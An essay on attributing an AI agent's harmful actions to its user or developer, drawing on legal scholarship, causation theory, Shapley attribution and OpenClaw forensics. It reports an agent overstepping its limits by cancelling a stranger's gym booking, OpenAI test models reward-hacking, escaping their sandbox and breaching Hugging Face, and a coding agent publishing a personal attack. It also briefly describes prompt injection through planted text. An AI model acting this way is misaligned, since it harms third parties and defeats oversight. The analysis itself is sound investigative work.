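# Could interpretability evidence show whether an AI agent's action came from its user or its developer?

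## Why it matters where an agent's action came from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, buy things or run code as well as answer questions. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that people can set one up themselves by giving a model instructions and access to something like web search. People usually give an agent a goal and leave the steps open. If one of those steps harms somebody, the user can say they never asked for it, and the company that trained the model can say the model did what it was told.

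Both are claims about where an action came from, and evidence could in principle support or undermine them. Investigators can test how the agent behaves, and they can also use interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model, which developed as a research field rather than a branch of forensics. It is still unclear whether any of this evidence is good enough to help a court apportion blame, but since the summer of 2026 there have been real incidents on which to test it.

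### A gym class and a break-in

On 10 August 2026 Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported what may be the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* credits their story and names the user only as Andrew. He wanted a place in a popular gym class. His agent ran on Anthropic's Claude model through OpenClaw, a platform for running personal agents.

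Andrew first asked the agent to book a class. It got around the booking limits and reserved places well before the system should have allowed. They were weeks early according to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, and months early according to Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026). Andrew then mentioned a waiting list, and the agent cancelled another customer's booking. The gym's software never checked that a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. The agent presented the cancellation as part of testing its capabilities, AUSCERT reported, and it could not give the customer the place back.

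Sources differ on what Andrew typed at the second step. In AUSCERT's version, he asked whether the agent could improve his position. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked it to move him up. The difference matters because "Yes, there is a flaw that would allow it" fully answers a question, whereas an instruction calls for action. Neither version mentions other customers, and Android Authority states that he never asked for anyone's removal. Still, moving one person up a queue puts someone else further back, and a lawyer for the developer would use that to argue that the agent's action came from Andrew's request.

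A day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, described the removal as achieving the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. It linked the removal to "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. ASD also listed conditions that make such behaviour more likely, including ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software. All three plausibly applied here, so the user's wording, the model and the gym's website may each explain part of what happened.

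In a much more serious incident a month earlier, the developer was also the party giving the task. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures hacking skill. For the test, it had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking requests and left off the filters that guard its public products. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

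No customer had asked for anything, so OpenAI could not point to one. The question of origin remained all the same, as a question about which of OpenAI's own decisions lay behind the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes to the agents "dangerous actions that no human directed", and then offers several partial explanations:

- The tasks invited trouble. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident.
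- Training may have strengthened the habit. Attempts to cheat by hunting for hidden files or probing the limits of the tools became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training process then reinforced them.
- OpenAI had not applied its normal safeguards. In a test it built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions.
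- Agents influenced each other. One agent noted in its reasoning that the assignment covered the test target and not Hugging Face, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted a "GO". Others read the same board and declined to take part.

OpenAI is explaining its own failure here, though two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation on the same day. OpenAI's account is useful because it identifies several kinds of cause for the action and puts numbers on some of them. The hundredfold figure makes it especially hard to give a simple answer. If a change in standing instructions and surrounding software nearly removes a behaviour, the behaviour came from the missing safeguards in one sense and from the model in another, because the lack of safeguards did not create the tendency.

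### The parties and the training

The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer* is the business that configures an agent and offers it to others, and the *user* gives it a task. According to *The Phantom Agent*, a legal white paper from Stanford (Gervais and Nay, 2026), developers shape behaviour through architecture, training data and training objectives; deployers choose the setting, the safeguards and who gets access; and users decide whether and how to rely on the output. The paper adds a fourth role, the integrator, who fits a system into a particular workflow. One party can hold several of these roles, and OpenAI held all of them in July. Andrew may have been a deployer as well as a user, depending on how much of his OpenClaw agent he configured himself.

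A model usually receives a *system prompt* before the user's message. This is a block of standing instructions that the deployer or developer typically writes and the user often never sees. It might set a tone, forbid certain purchases or require confirmation before a payment. But it might also include an instruction to solve problems without bothering the user. That instruction would make the agent more likely to read Andrew's second message aggressively, and Andrew might not know that it existed.

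The developer's influence comes mostly from training, which has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable, and the model picks up general knowledge along the way, including how booking systems work and how they fail. *Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This includes cheating, if cheating earns a high score. OpenAI named this problem, called "reward hacking", as a primary driver of the Hugging Face incident.

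An agent's training doesn't appear in the transcript. Nobody at Anthropic wrote an instruction about gym classes, and Andrew's chat history would show his words and the agent's actions, but nothing from the developer. This favours developers in any dispute that relies only on the text of the conversation.

Investigators can learn more from three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the agent did at the time and what it does when investigators rerun it with something changed. Internal evidence comes from measuring the model's computation as it produces an action. Stated reasoning is the model's written explanation of its action, such as the remark about testing capabilities, and it may not match what caused the action.

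### What the law does with the answer

Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. This rules out the easiest defense for both developers and users.

The same section lets a defendant bring evidence on causation (whether its conduct produced the harm), foreseeability (whether it could have anticipated the harm) and the comparative fault of others (how the blame divides). According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the statute does not impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof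 of fault.

This shifts the dispute to whether the user or the developer was responsible. Suppose the gym had been in Los Angeles and the stranger had sued. Andrew could not argue in his defense that the agent acted alone, but he could try to show that Anthropic's training made this sort of shortcut likely and that Anthropic should have known. Anthropic could reply that the shortcut resulted from his request or the permissions he granted. Each would have a reason to produce evidence about where the action came from, and to favor evidence that implicated the other.

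The law is less clear elsewhere in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites a Bloomberg report in which legal experts noted that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. It is also unsettled whether the company that built the model or the one that deployed it should be held responsible for the harm. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

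Gervais and Nay think existing law offers more than that. They argue that courts have always had to infer intent from conduct, and that courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose while responsibility stays with the humans and companies behind it. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do this: the system's autonomy and initiative, its persistence towards a goal, how much its design induces people to rely on it, its opacity, and the setting where it is deployed. Lee and colleagues, who are practising lawyers, caution that these factors are not an established legal test.

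The factor on autonomy bears most directly on Andrew's case. Gervais and Nay hold that a wider gap between what a human directed and what the system did makes a stronger case for treating the behaviour as significant in itself, not as a mechanical extension of the instruction. They ran experiments to show that such gaps occur. Across fifty trials in which one failure followed another, their agents never drifted from the assigned goal. Under extreme constraints, agents switched programming languages or implemented cryptography by hand, which nothing in the prompts had suggested. The gap in these experiments was therefore in the agents' methods, not their goals. The same seems true of Andrew's agent, and the word "gap" covers both inventing a method and taking up a new aim.

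The opacity factor gives developers a reason to care about interpretability. If a defendant controls a system but cannot explain or reconstruct its behaviour, Gervais and Nay would let courts draw an adverse inference, meaning courts could assume the missing explanation would have hurt the defendant.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, draws the distinction between means and ends that the autonomy factor lacks. The paper sorts interactions into three types. In *pure tool use* the human controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning* the human and the agent divide the work, most often with the human setting the goal and the agent choosing the means. In *autonomous drift* the agent changes its own intermediate goals, or starts acting without checking back, and ends up outside any plan the user endorsed. Yao would have courts classify the particular harmful step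 and not the incident as a whole, by putting four questions to the interaction log:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a human set?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance because it was irreversible or affected a third party?

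For the removal of the stranger, the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second is probably yes, since deleting someone ahead in a queue is a means of moving up it. The answer to the third is doubtful, because the booking system technically accepted the cancellation but Andrew had no right to make it. The step clearly crossed a boundary of the fourth kind. That makes it collaborative planning with an unauthorised means. Yao gives a similar example, in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and found that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The user chose the goal but not the method, so the developer or deployer who left the agent unconstrained should be liable for a harmful method, unless the user knowingly granted sweeping authority.

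The remark about testing capabilities complicates this. If the agent was exploring what it could do rather than pursuing Andrew's place in the class, the chain in the second question breaks and the step looks more like drift. Under Yao's scheme, the user would then have no liability and the developer would face strict product liability. Who is liable could therefore depend on one sentence of machine-written explanation, and the log isn't enough to establish whether that sentence is true.

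Yao nonetheless wants courts to rely on the log and not examine the model's internals. Yao contends that interpretability "cannot bear the evidentiary weight that tort adjudication demands". That may well be right, but Yao uses it as a premise, and it needs to be checked for each interpretability method.

At least one regulator puts even more weight on the instruction. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose". He argued that when a tool carries out an order, people don't treat the tool itself as the problem. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), whose summary draws on the Reuters report, adds that Ferguson also said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems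 carrying out instructions someone had given them. These were conference remarks, not a rule, and Reuters understood them to be aimed at developers who instruct agents.

Ferguson's claim and OpenAI's "no human directed" are probably about different things, since they would otherwise be hard to reconcile. OpenAI instructed its models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, but not to attack Hugging Face. An audit trail would therefore show an agent that followed its instructions in its goal but departed from them in its choice of target. Any useful test has to separate what an instruction required from what the system added to it, which the phrase "followed instructions" does not do.

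### Fault without opening the system

Some legal scholars doubt that courts will often need to examine a model's internals. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, Lior argued, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for firms that host or deploy models when their choices contributed to the harm.

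This is a strong point, and it probably settles many cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The evidence for that is largely in a company's emails, test reports and release decisions. OpenAI says its monitoring tools did not run on the evaluations in question, and that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if they had. One can assess that omission without knowing anything about the model's internal states.

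New legislation could further reduce a victim's need to prove how an agent came to act. Stanciuc describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The EU's new product liability rules, which take effect in December 2026, make claims over defective software easier. However, a developer that has compensated a victim may still want to recover part of the money from someone else.

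The red-light example works so well partly because the passenger in a driverless car only chooses a destination, so nobody suspects the passenger of having asked for the red light. An agent's user gives instructions in words and can ask for a great deal without spelling it out. In Andrew's case, the circumstances alone show that something went wrong, and perhaps that Anthropic or the gym's software supplier should have prevented it. They don't show whether a more cautious agent would have read the same message and left the stranger alone, which would count against the developer, or whether almost any capable agent would have done what this one did, which would shift some responsibility back towards the request.

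## What it means for an action to come from the user or the developer

"The action came from the user" can mean that the user's words required the action, or only that they made it more likely. A user who tells an agent "get me into that class" has not required it to delete a stranger's booking, though the message may well have made the deletion more likely. A careful reading of the instruction largely settles what it required. How much more likely it made the action is a causal question, and answering it requires a comparison with another instruction or another model.

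### What the instruction required

An *entailed act* is one that every acceptable way of carrying out the instruction would include, given what the agent knew. An *introduced choice* is an act the agent selected that the instruction left open or excluded. A way of carrying out the instruction is acceptable if a reasonable person who gave that instruction and meant it would accept it, even if it is unlawful. If a user writes "cancel the booking of the person ahead of me", the cancellation is an entailed act, even if it is wrong, because nothing else would count as doing what the user asked.

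Users rarely spell out entailed acts. Booking a class involves opening the gym's website and entering a member's name, and nobody approves each step. ASD remarks that Andrew had not explicitly approved the stranger's removal, but that alone does not make the removal an introduced choice. Whether it is one depends on whether the agent could have done what he asked without removing the stranger.

Suppose the class is full and Andrew is on the waiting list. The table tests the cancellation against four possible wordings.

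| Instruction | Acceptable ways to carry it out | Cancelling a stranger's booking |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me in if there is a place" | Check, and report that the class is full | Excluded, because there is no place |
| "Is there any way to move me up the list?" | Look into it and answer | Excluded, because an answer is all he asked for |
| "Move me up the list" | Ask the gym, use whatever the booking system offers members, or report failure | Left open |
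| "Get me in, whatever it takes" | Any of these, or pay for a better membership, or check for dropouts every minute | Left open, and arguably permitted |

The cancellation is an introduced choice under all four. "Move me up the list" is a harder case than it looks, because fulfilling the request always means displacing somebody. But it doesn't require cancelling that person's booking, since the gym's staff could have reordered the list or somebody could have dropped out.

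A user who says "whatever it takes" waives many objections, and a court could fairly hold the phrase against them. But the phrase permits many routes without requiring any particular one. It would come close to entailing the cancellation only if the agent knew that no other route existed. Even then, most people use the phrase loosely and would expect to hear about a step like this first. If the agent had replied that the only way up was to cancel someone's booking, and Andrew had written back "do it", his instruction would have entailed the cancellation.

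Men's Fitness identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the technology company Affinda, and reports that he was fourth on the list and asked whether he could move higher. That request ruled out the cancellation, whereas the instruction in the Axios version did not. The cancellation is an introduced choice in both versions, but the agent overstepped further if Bird only asked a question.

A test this strict leaves few harmful acts on the user's side. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that anticipating every scenario in a task description would be impossibly costly, so every instruction leaves something open. Investigators need finer labels for what happens in that open space. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a forensic study of OpenClaw, propose a spectrum with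 four classes:

- The user *directly instructed* the action.
- The agent *derived it from an ambiguous instruction*.
- The agent *initiated* it.
- The origin is *indeterminate*.

Directly instructed actions are entailed. Derived and agent-initiated actions are both introduced choices, but derived actions serve the request and agent-initiated ones don't. Yao discusses a case near the border between these two. An operator gave a coding agent broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. After a software maintainer rejected its code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent initiated the attack, since nobody had asked for one, but the operator had asked it to blog. Yao therefore treats writing the attack as drift and publishing it as a step within the delegated task.

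Andrew's case is just as unclear. We can't classify the action without evidence, beyond the agent's own remark about testing, that shows whether the agent cancelled the booking to move Andrew up.

### Why "which one caused it?" is the wrong question

Under the standard legal test, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. The agent would presumably have left the waiting list alone without Andrew's message, and it could not have read the message and found the flaw without Anthropic's training, so both are but-for causes. The gym's failure to check who was cancelling is another. But Andrew's messages and Anthropic's training are also but-for causes of everything else the agent has done for him, including the bookings that harmed nobody, so the test cannot separate the user's contribution from the developer's.

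Lawyers have long had to decide which of an event's many necessary factors count as its causes. Lipton, in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes how H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré divided such factors into causes and "mere conditions". They argued that this division is often a matter of fact and rests on distinctions people draw in everyday life. Everyday judgement is probably a weaker guide to AI agents, because people have so little shared experience of what a normal agent does.

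Computer scientists have developed a more exact account of *actual causation*, which concerns the causes of one particular event and not a general tendency. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revises a definition that he and Judea Pearl introduced in 2001. An analyst first writes down a causal model, meaning a list of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. A factor is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

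1. The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. For some set of other variables, possibly an empty one, changing the factor while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

When the set of variables held fixed is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. Holding other variables fixed matters when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Andrew's agent also had a scheduled task to clear waiting lists at noon, and his message set off the cancellation at 11:40. Without the message, the stranger would have lost the place at noon, so the message fails the but-for test. It is still a cause under Halpern's definition, because the noon task actually cancelled nothing, and if we hold that fixed and remove the message, the stranger keeps the place. The noon task is not a cause,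 because the stranger loses the place without it, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

The definition also distinguishes two ways causes can combine. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either would have been enough, the pair is the cause, and each is only *part* of a cause. A user's message and a trained model combine in the first way, since neither does anything alone. Two sets of instructions can combine in the second way, for example when a user writes "whatever it takes", the deployer's system prompt contains "never come back without a result", and either line would have been enough. Each author could truthfully say that the action would have happened without their line, but both lines are still part of the cause.

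In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this all-or-nothing notion into a number. A factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has degree 1. They built the measure on the original 2001 definition, which lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values or set them to values they never had.

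This measure would give two redundant instructions 1/2 each, but it would give the user's message and the trained model 1 each, because the outcome already depends on both. The measure is useful for showing how far other factors made a contribution unnecessary, but disputes between users and developers are rarely about that.

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is more useful here. It is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. A doctor who could not have known about a drug's side effect may be fully responsible for a death it causes but not to blame. A developer can measure how often its model takes unauthorised steps. Suppose the developer measured a rate of 40% for messages like Andrew's, while an ordinary user could reasonably have guessed 1%. Their degrees of blame would then be about 0.4 and 0.01, although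 both had a degree of responsibility of 1. The head of AI at a technology company might be expected to guess higher than most users. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, so the degree of blame is not a full measure of fault.

All these results depend on the causal model the analyst wrote down. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives the example of a man with lung cancer. If the model has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot count as a cause. Halpern regards this dependence as a strength, because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world. But it also lets an interested party influence the result by leaving out a variable. If the model has no variable for the system prompt, the prompt cannot count as a cause of the agent's action, and the company that wrote the prompt may be the one commissioning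 the analysis.

### Why this act and not another?

A *contrastive* question is more productive. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophical work which holds that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", with Q left unsaid. When a journalist asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that this was where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

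Miller adopts Lipton's rule that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Causes that the two cases share therefore can't explain the difference. For example, a barn fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why this barn burned down and others didn't, because the others had oxygen too.

Applied to agents, this makes the answer depend heavily on the comparison:

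- Why did this agent cancel the booking when another model, given the same message, did not? The message is the same in both cases, so the answer must lie in the model or its set-up.
- Why did this agent cancel for Andrew and not for someone who asked more gently? Now the model drops out and the wording remains.
- Why did the same agent, with the same message, cancel on Monday and not on Tuesday? The explanation is either chance or some change in the surroundings.

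A user will prefer to compare models, while a developer will prefer to compare users. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions.

Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything. Miller reports Temple's argument that "why P rather than Q?" is only another way of asking "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that a full answer to the second question would have to explain the absence of Q and everything that led to P, including background conditions such as oxygen, which is more than anyone wants to know. His reply is especially persuasive for language models, since the full history of an agent's action includes an enormous amount of training text.

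The law may already offer a way to choose the comparison. Schaffer (2010) argues in *Contrastive causation in the law* that when courts decide whether a breach of duty caused a loss, they implicitly compare the defendant's conduct with lawful conduct, and the actual outcome with one in which the plaintiff was better off. For an agent, this suggests comparing the user's message with one a careful user would have sent, and the developer's model with one a careful developer would have released.

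Somebody still has to decide what "careful" means. Broadbent (2009) also defends a contrastive account, and holds in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question. This is in tension with Hart and Honoré's view. Broadbent's view seems to fit agents better, because an engineer can measure how two models differ in their behaviour, but not which one the developer had a duty to build.

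### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators run an agent many times in a copy of the gym's booking system and count how often it gains unauthorised access. They test the model that did the harm and a comparison model, giving each the user's actual instruction and a milder one.

| | Milder instruction | Actual instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 0% | 5% |
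| This model | 10% | 40% |

Giving this model the milder instruction would have lowered the rate by 30 points, and giving the actual instruction to the comparison model would have lowered it by 35. The developer's expert can say that the wording accounts for 30 of the 40 points, and the user's expert can say that the model accounts for 35. Both are right, although the two figures add up to 65.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among several players, avoids this double counting. It introduces the players one at a time, charges each with the change on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. Here the players are the instruction and the model, so there are only two orders:

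- With the instruction first, the rate goes from 0% to 5%, and the model then takes it to 40%. The instruction gets 5 points and the model 35.
- With the model first, the rate goes from 0% to 10%, and the instruction then takes it to 40%. The model gets 10 points and the instruction 30.

The averages are 17.5 points for the instruction and 22.5 points for the model, which add up to 40. For n factors, v(S) is the rate when the factors in a group S take their actual form and the rest take their comparison form. The share of factor i is the sum, over every group S of the other factors, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

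The actual instruction adds only 5 points when given to the comparison model, and this model adds only 10 points under the milder instruction. The other 25 points are *interaction*, which appears only when this model receives this instruction. The Shapley value splits them evenly because its rules treat the two factors symmetrically, but no measurement supports an even split over any other. The result therefore does not establish that the action was 44% the user's doing and 56% the developer's.

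A court might assign the whole interaction to the developer because a firm request should never make a model break in. The user's share would then be 5 and the developer's 35. If the court instead assigned the interaction to the user, for pushing a system known to be risky, the user's share would be 30 and the developer's 10. The four measured rates are consistent with either division.

Computing Shapley values requires defining what it means for a factor to be absent, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that different definitions give very different results. This weakens a common argument for the Shapley value, which is that it is the only method with a particular set of attractive properties. For instance, the shares always add up to the total, and a factor that makes no difference gets nothing.

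Investigators cannot simply remove an instruction, because an agent with no task does nothing. They have to replace it with something else, called the *baseline*. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the same difficulty with tabular data, where a neutral baseline rarely exists and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result.

The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how much this matters. In every row, this model gains unauthorised access 40% of the time when given the actual instruction, and only the comparisons change.

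| Comparison | This model, other instruction | Other model, actual instruction | Other model, other instruction | Instruction's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 5% | 0% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Instruction that forbids affecting other customers | 1% | 5% | 0% | 22 | 18 |
| Instruction almost identical to the real one | 35% | 5% | 4% | 3 | 33 |
| Less cautious comparison model | 10% | 30% | 5% | 27.5 | 7.5 |

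The instruction's share ranges from 3 to 27.5 points depending on the baseline, even though the user's words and the agent's action stay the same. An expert who could choose the baseline after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion. Schaffer's approach would rule out some baselines, such as the near-identical instruction, which is no more careful than the real one. But his approach would not settle whether a careful user has to mention other customers, which determines whether the instruction or the model gets the larger share.

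The comparison model also has to be capable enough to find the flaw. A weaker model may leave the stranger's booking alone only because it never finds the flaw, and its 5% would then reflect a lack of ability rather than restraint.

Estimating shares from a company's logs, by averaging over past cases that resemble this one, avoids the reruns but can give credit to inputs the model ignored. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a method of this kind on a simple model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the method still gave those seven some of the credit, while substituting baseline values correctly gave them none. Similarly, if an agent's customers on an expensive plan tended to write pushier messages, the plan could receive a share of the blame even though the model never saw it.

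Even well-chosen reruns show only how often an action tends to occur, but the stranger lost a booking on a single occasion. With this model, the milder instruction still leads to unauthorised access in 10% of runs, so nobody can be sure that it would have saved that booking.

### The full list of possible sources

"The instruction" and "the model" are both simplifications. When an agent does something its user didn't ask for, the candidates include:

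- **The user's side of the context.** This covers the latest message, earlier messages, and any notes about the user that the agent has saved. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps a file of the user's projects and preferences, which grows over time.
- **The system prompt**, which the developer, the deployer or, on a self-hosted agent, the user may have written.
- **Intended training.** A developer may have deliberately trained a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle.
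- **Unintended side effects of training**, such as the cheating that OpenAI found its own training had reinforced. Gabison and Xian list others, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they would like.
- **The deployer's configuration**, meaning the tools, the permissions and the points at which the agent must ask for confirmation. Gabison and Xian note that companies offering agents mostly get their models from other providers or from open-source projects.
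- **Text planted by a third party.** An agent reads web pages and emails as it works, and an attacker can hide commands in them. In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), the computer scientist Yue Xiao says that stealing personal data from OpenClaw users in this way is relatively easy. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in which someone filed what looked like a performance report. Its title contained an instruction to install a particular software package.
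- **Chance.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and software usually picks among them partly at random. As Gruber and Hilgert stress, identical inputs need not leave identical traces.
- **The surroundings**, such as a booking system that lets one customer cancel another's place.

Chance is unusual on this list because it can explain why the agent cancelled a booking on this run and not on the one before, but nobody can shift responsibility onto it. A developer that releases a model with a 40% rate of unauthorised access has accepted that it will happen to some users.

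Whether the developer intended to train a trait into the model may matter a great deal in court. The developer can be asked to justify an intended trait as a design choice, but if the trait was a side effect, the argument is more likely to be about whether testing should have caught it. Evidence of what the developer intended has to come from its training records or from comparing versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Rerunning the finished model will not distinguish intended traits from side effects, because both are stored in the same internal numbers.

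Splitting a party's contribution into pieces can also change its total share. Suppose that in the first example the 25 points of interaction appear only if the system prompt also contains a line telling the agent not to bother the user. The Shapley value then divides those points equally among three ingredients instead of two, so the instruction's share falls from 17.5 points to about 13.3. If the developer wrote the system prompt, the developer's combined share rises from 22.5 to about 26.7. The agent behaves as before, but about 4 points have moved from the instruction to the developer because the developer's contribution now counts as two ingredients. Reporting the interaction separately would be safer than including it in the shares.

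### Two objections

No measurement can settle what an instruction entails, because that is a matter of interpretation. Gruber and Hilgert accept this when they describe attribution as an interpretive activity that recovers no new evidence. Two sensible people can disagree about whether "move me up the list" allows the agent to cancel a booking, and running the agent more times will not resolve their disagreement. The definition of an entailed act depends on what is "acceptable", which a judge or jury would have to decide.

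If a court decides that the instruction excluded the cancellation, reruns can still show how often this model oversteps such instructions and whether other models do too. Paraphrasing the instruction offers a further check, since Gabison and Xian note that a model's behaviour can vary when the same request is worded differently. Suppose the model overstepped in 40% of reruns with one wording and 10% with another, though any reader would treat the two as equivalent. Because the user asked for the same thing both times, the difference would come from the model's sensitivity to phrasing. It would be unfair to attribute that difference to the user merely because it appeared when the instruction changed.

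The other objection is that competing models may share a bad habit, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Some may even be the same model, since agent companies often build on another company's. So if a developer shows that five competing models also cancel the stranger's booking, it doesn't follow that the request called for it. In the last row of the baseline table, switching to a less cautious comparison model raised the instruction's share from 17.5 points to 27.5, although the instruction was no more demanding than before.

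This objection weakens the evidence much more when every model cancels than when one doesn't. If a capable model receives the same message, finds the same flaw and leaves the stranger alone, that is good evidence that the message did not require the cancellation. If every model cancels, the message may have required it, or the models may share a defect. Human assistants would then be a better comparison, because their behavior didn't come from the same training runs. If most of them, given Andrew's message and told about the flaw, asked him first, the models' agreement would be better evidence of how companies train agents than of what Andrew requested.

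## The records an investigation starts from

To rerun Andrew's agent with a different message, investigators first have to restore it to the state it was in when it cancelled the booking. How closely they can do this depends on what the agent left on his computer and what several companies have kept. The best evidence on what stays on the computer is Gruber and Hilgert's forensic study, which covers OpenClaw, the platform Andrew used.

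### What stays on the computer

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and read its source code to see where it was likely to store data. They then carried out one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or having the agent start a *subagent*, a helper that takes over part of a task. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk. A program compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that was new, missing, renamed or altered. After filtering out the operating system's activity, they were left with the traces of that action.

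The traces fall into five groups:

| Group | What it can establish | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the agent arrived at an action | Reasoning text in the session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings files with dated backups, and text files that set its persona and limits |
| Knowledge | What it had learned | Daily notes, a long-term memory file, a profile of the user |
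| Communication | Who told it what, and through which channel | Transcripts, channel settings, received attachments |
| Actions | What it did | Tool calls and results in the transcripts, logs of scheduled jobs |

The session transcripts matter most. Each line is a record with its own identifier and that of its parent record. The records include the user's messages, the agent's replies and reasoning text, tool calls with their results, and any switch to another model. Deleting a session in OpenClaw only renames the file, so investigators can often recover it.

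The separate runtime logs are easier to lose, because OpenClaw deletes any that are over 24 hours old when it starts up. They are worth saving, since a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests tampering. Restarting a misbehaving agent two days later may therefore destroy the best check on its transcript.

OpenClaw keeps more records than some other systems. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with published studies of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and of the ChatGPT phone app. Those studies recovered almost nothing about reasoning or actions, although the AutoGen researchers had not looked for reasoning text.

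### Tracing the cancellation back

Suppose Andrew kept his disk. An investigator would start from the harmful act and work backwards:

1. Find the tool call that cancelled the booking. Its record gives the tool's name and the exact arguments, and a second record with the same call identifier gives the result and the time.
2. Read the reasoning text that comes with the call, if there is any, and note what it refers to. It may cite a user message, a saved memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning.
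3. Follow the records up to the user's message. If Andrew wrote through Telegram, the message has a header with the sender's name, account number and time.

The records would show what Andrew typed, which published accounts disagree about, and whether the agent cancelled the booking straight after his message or only after a long series of other attempts. That would help classify the act under Gruber and Hilgert's four classes, which range from directly instructed to indeterminate. But the records give only the order of events, and the agent's reasoning text may not be true.

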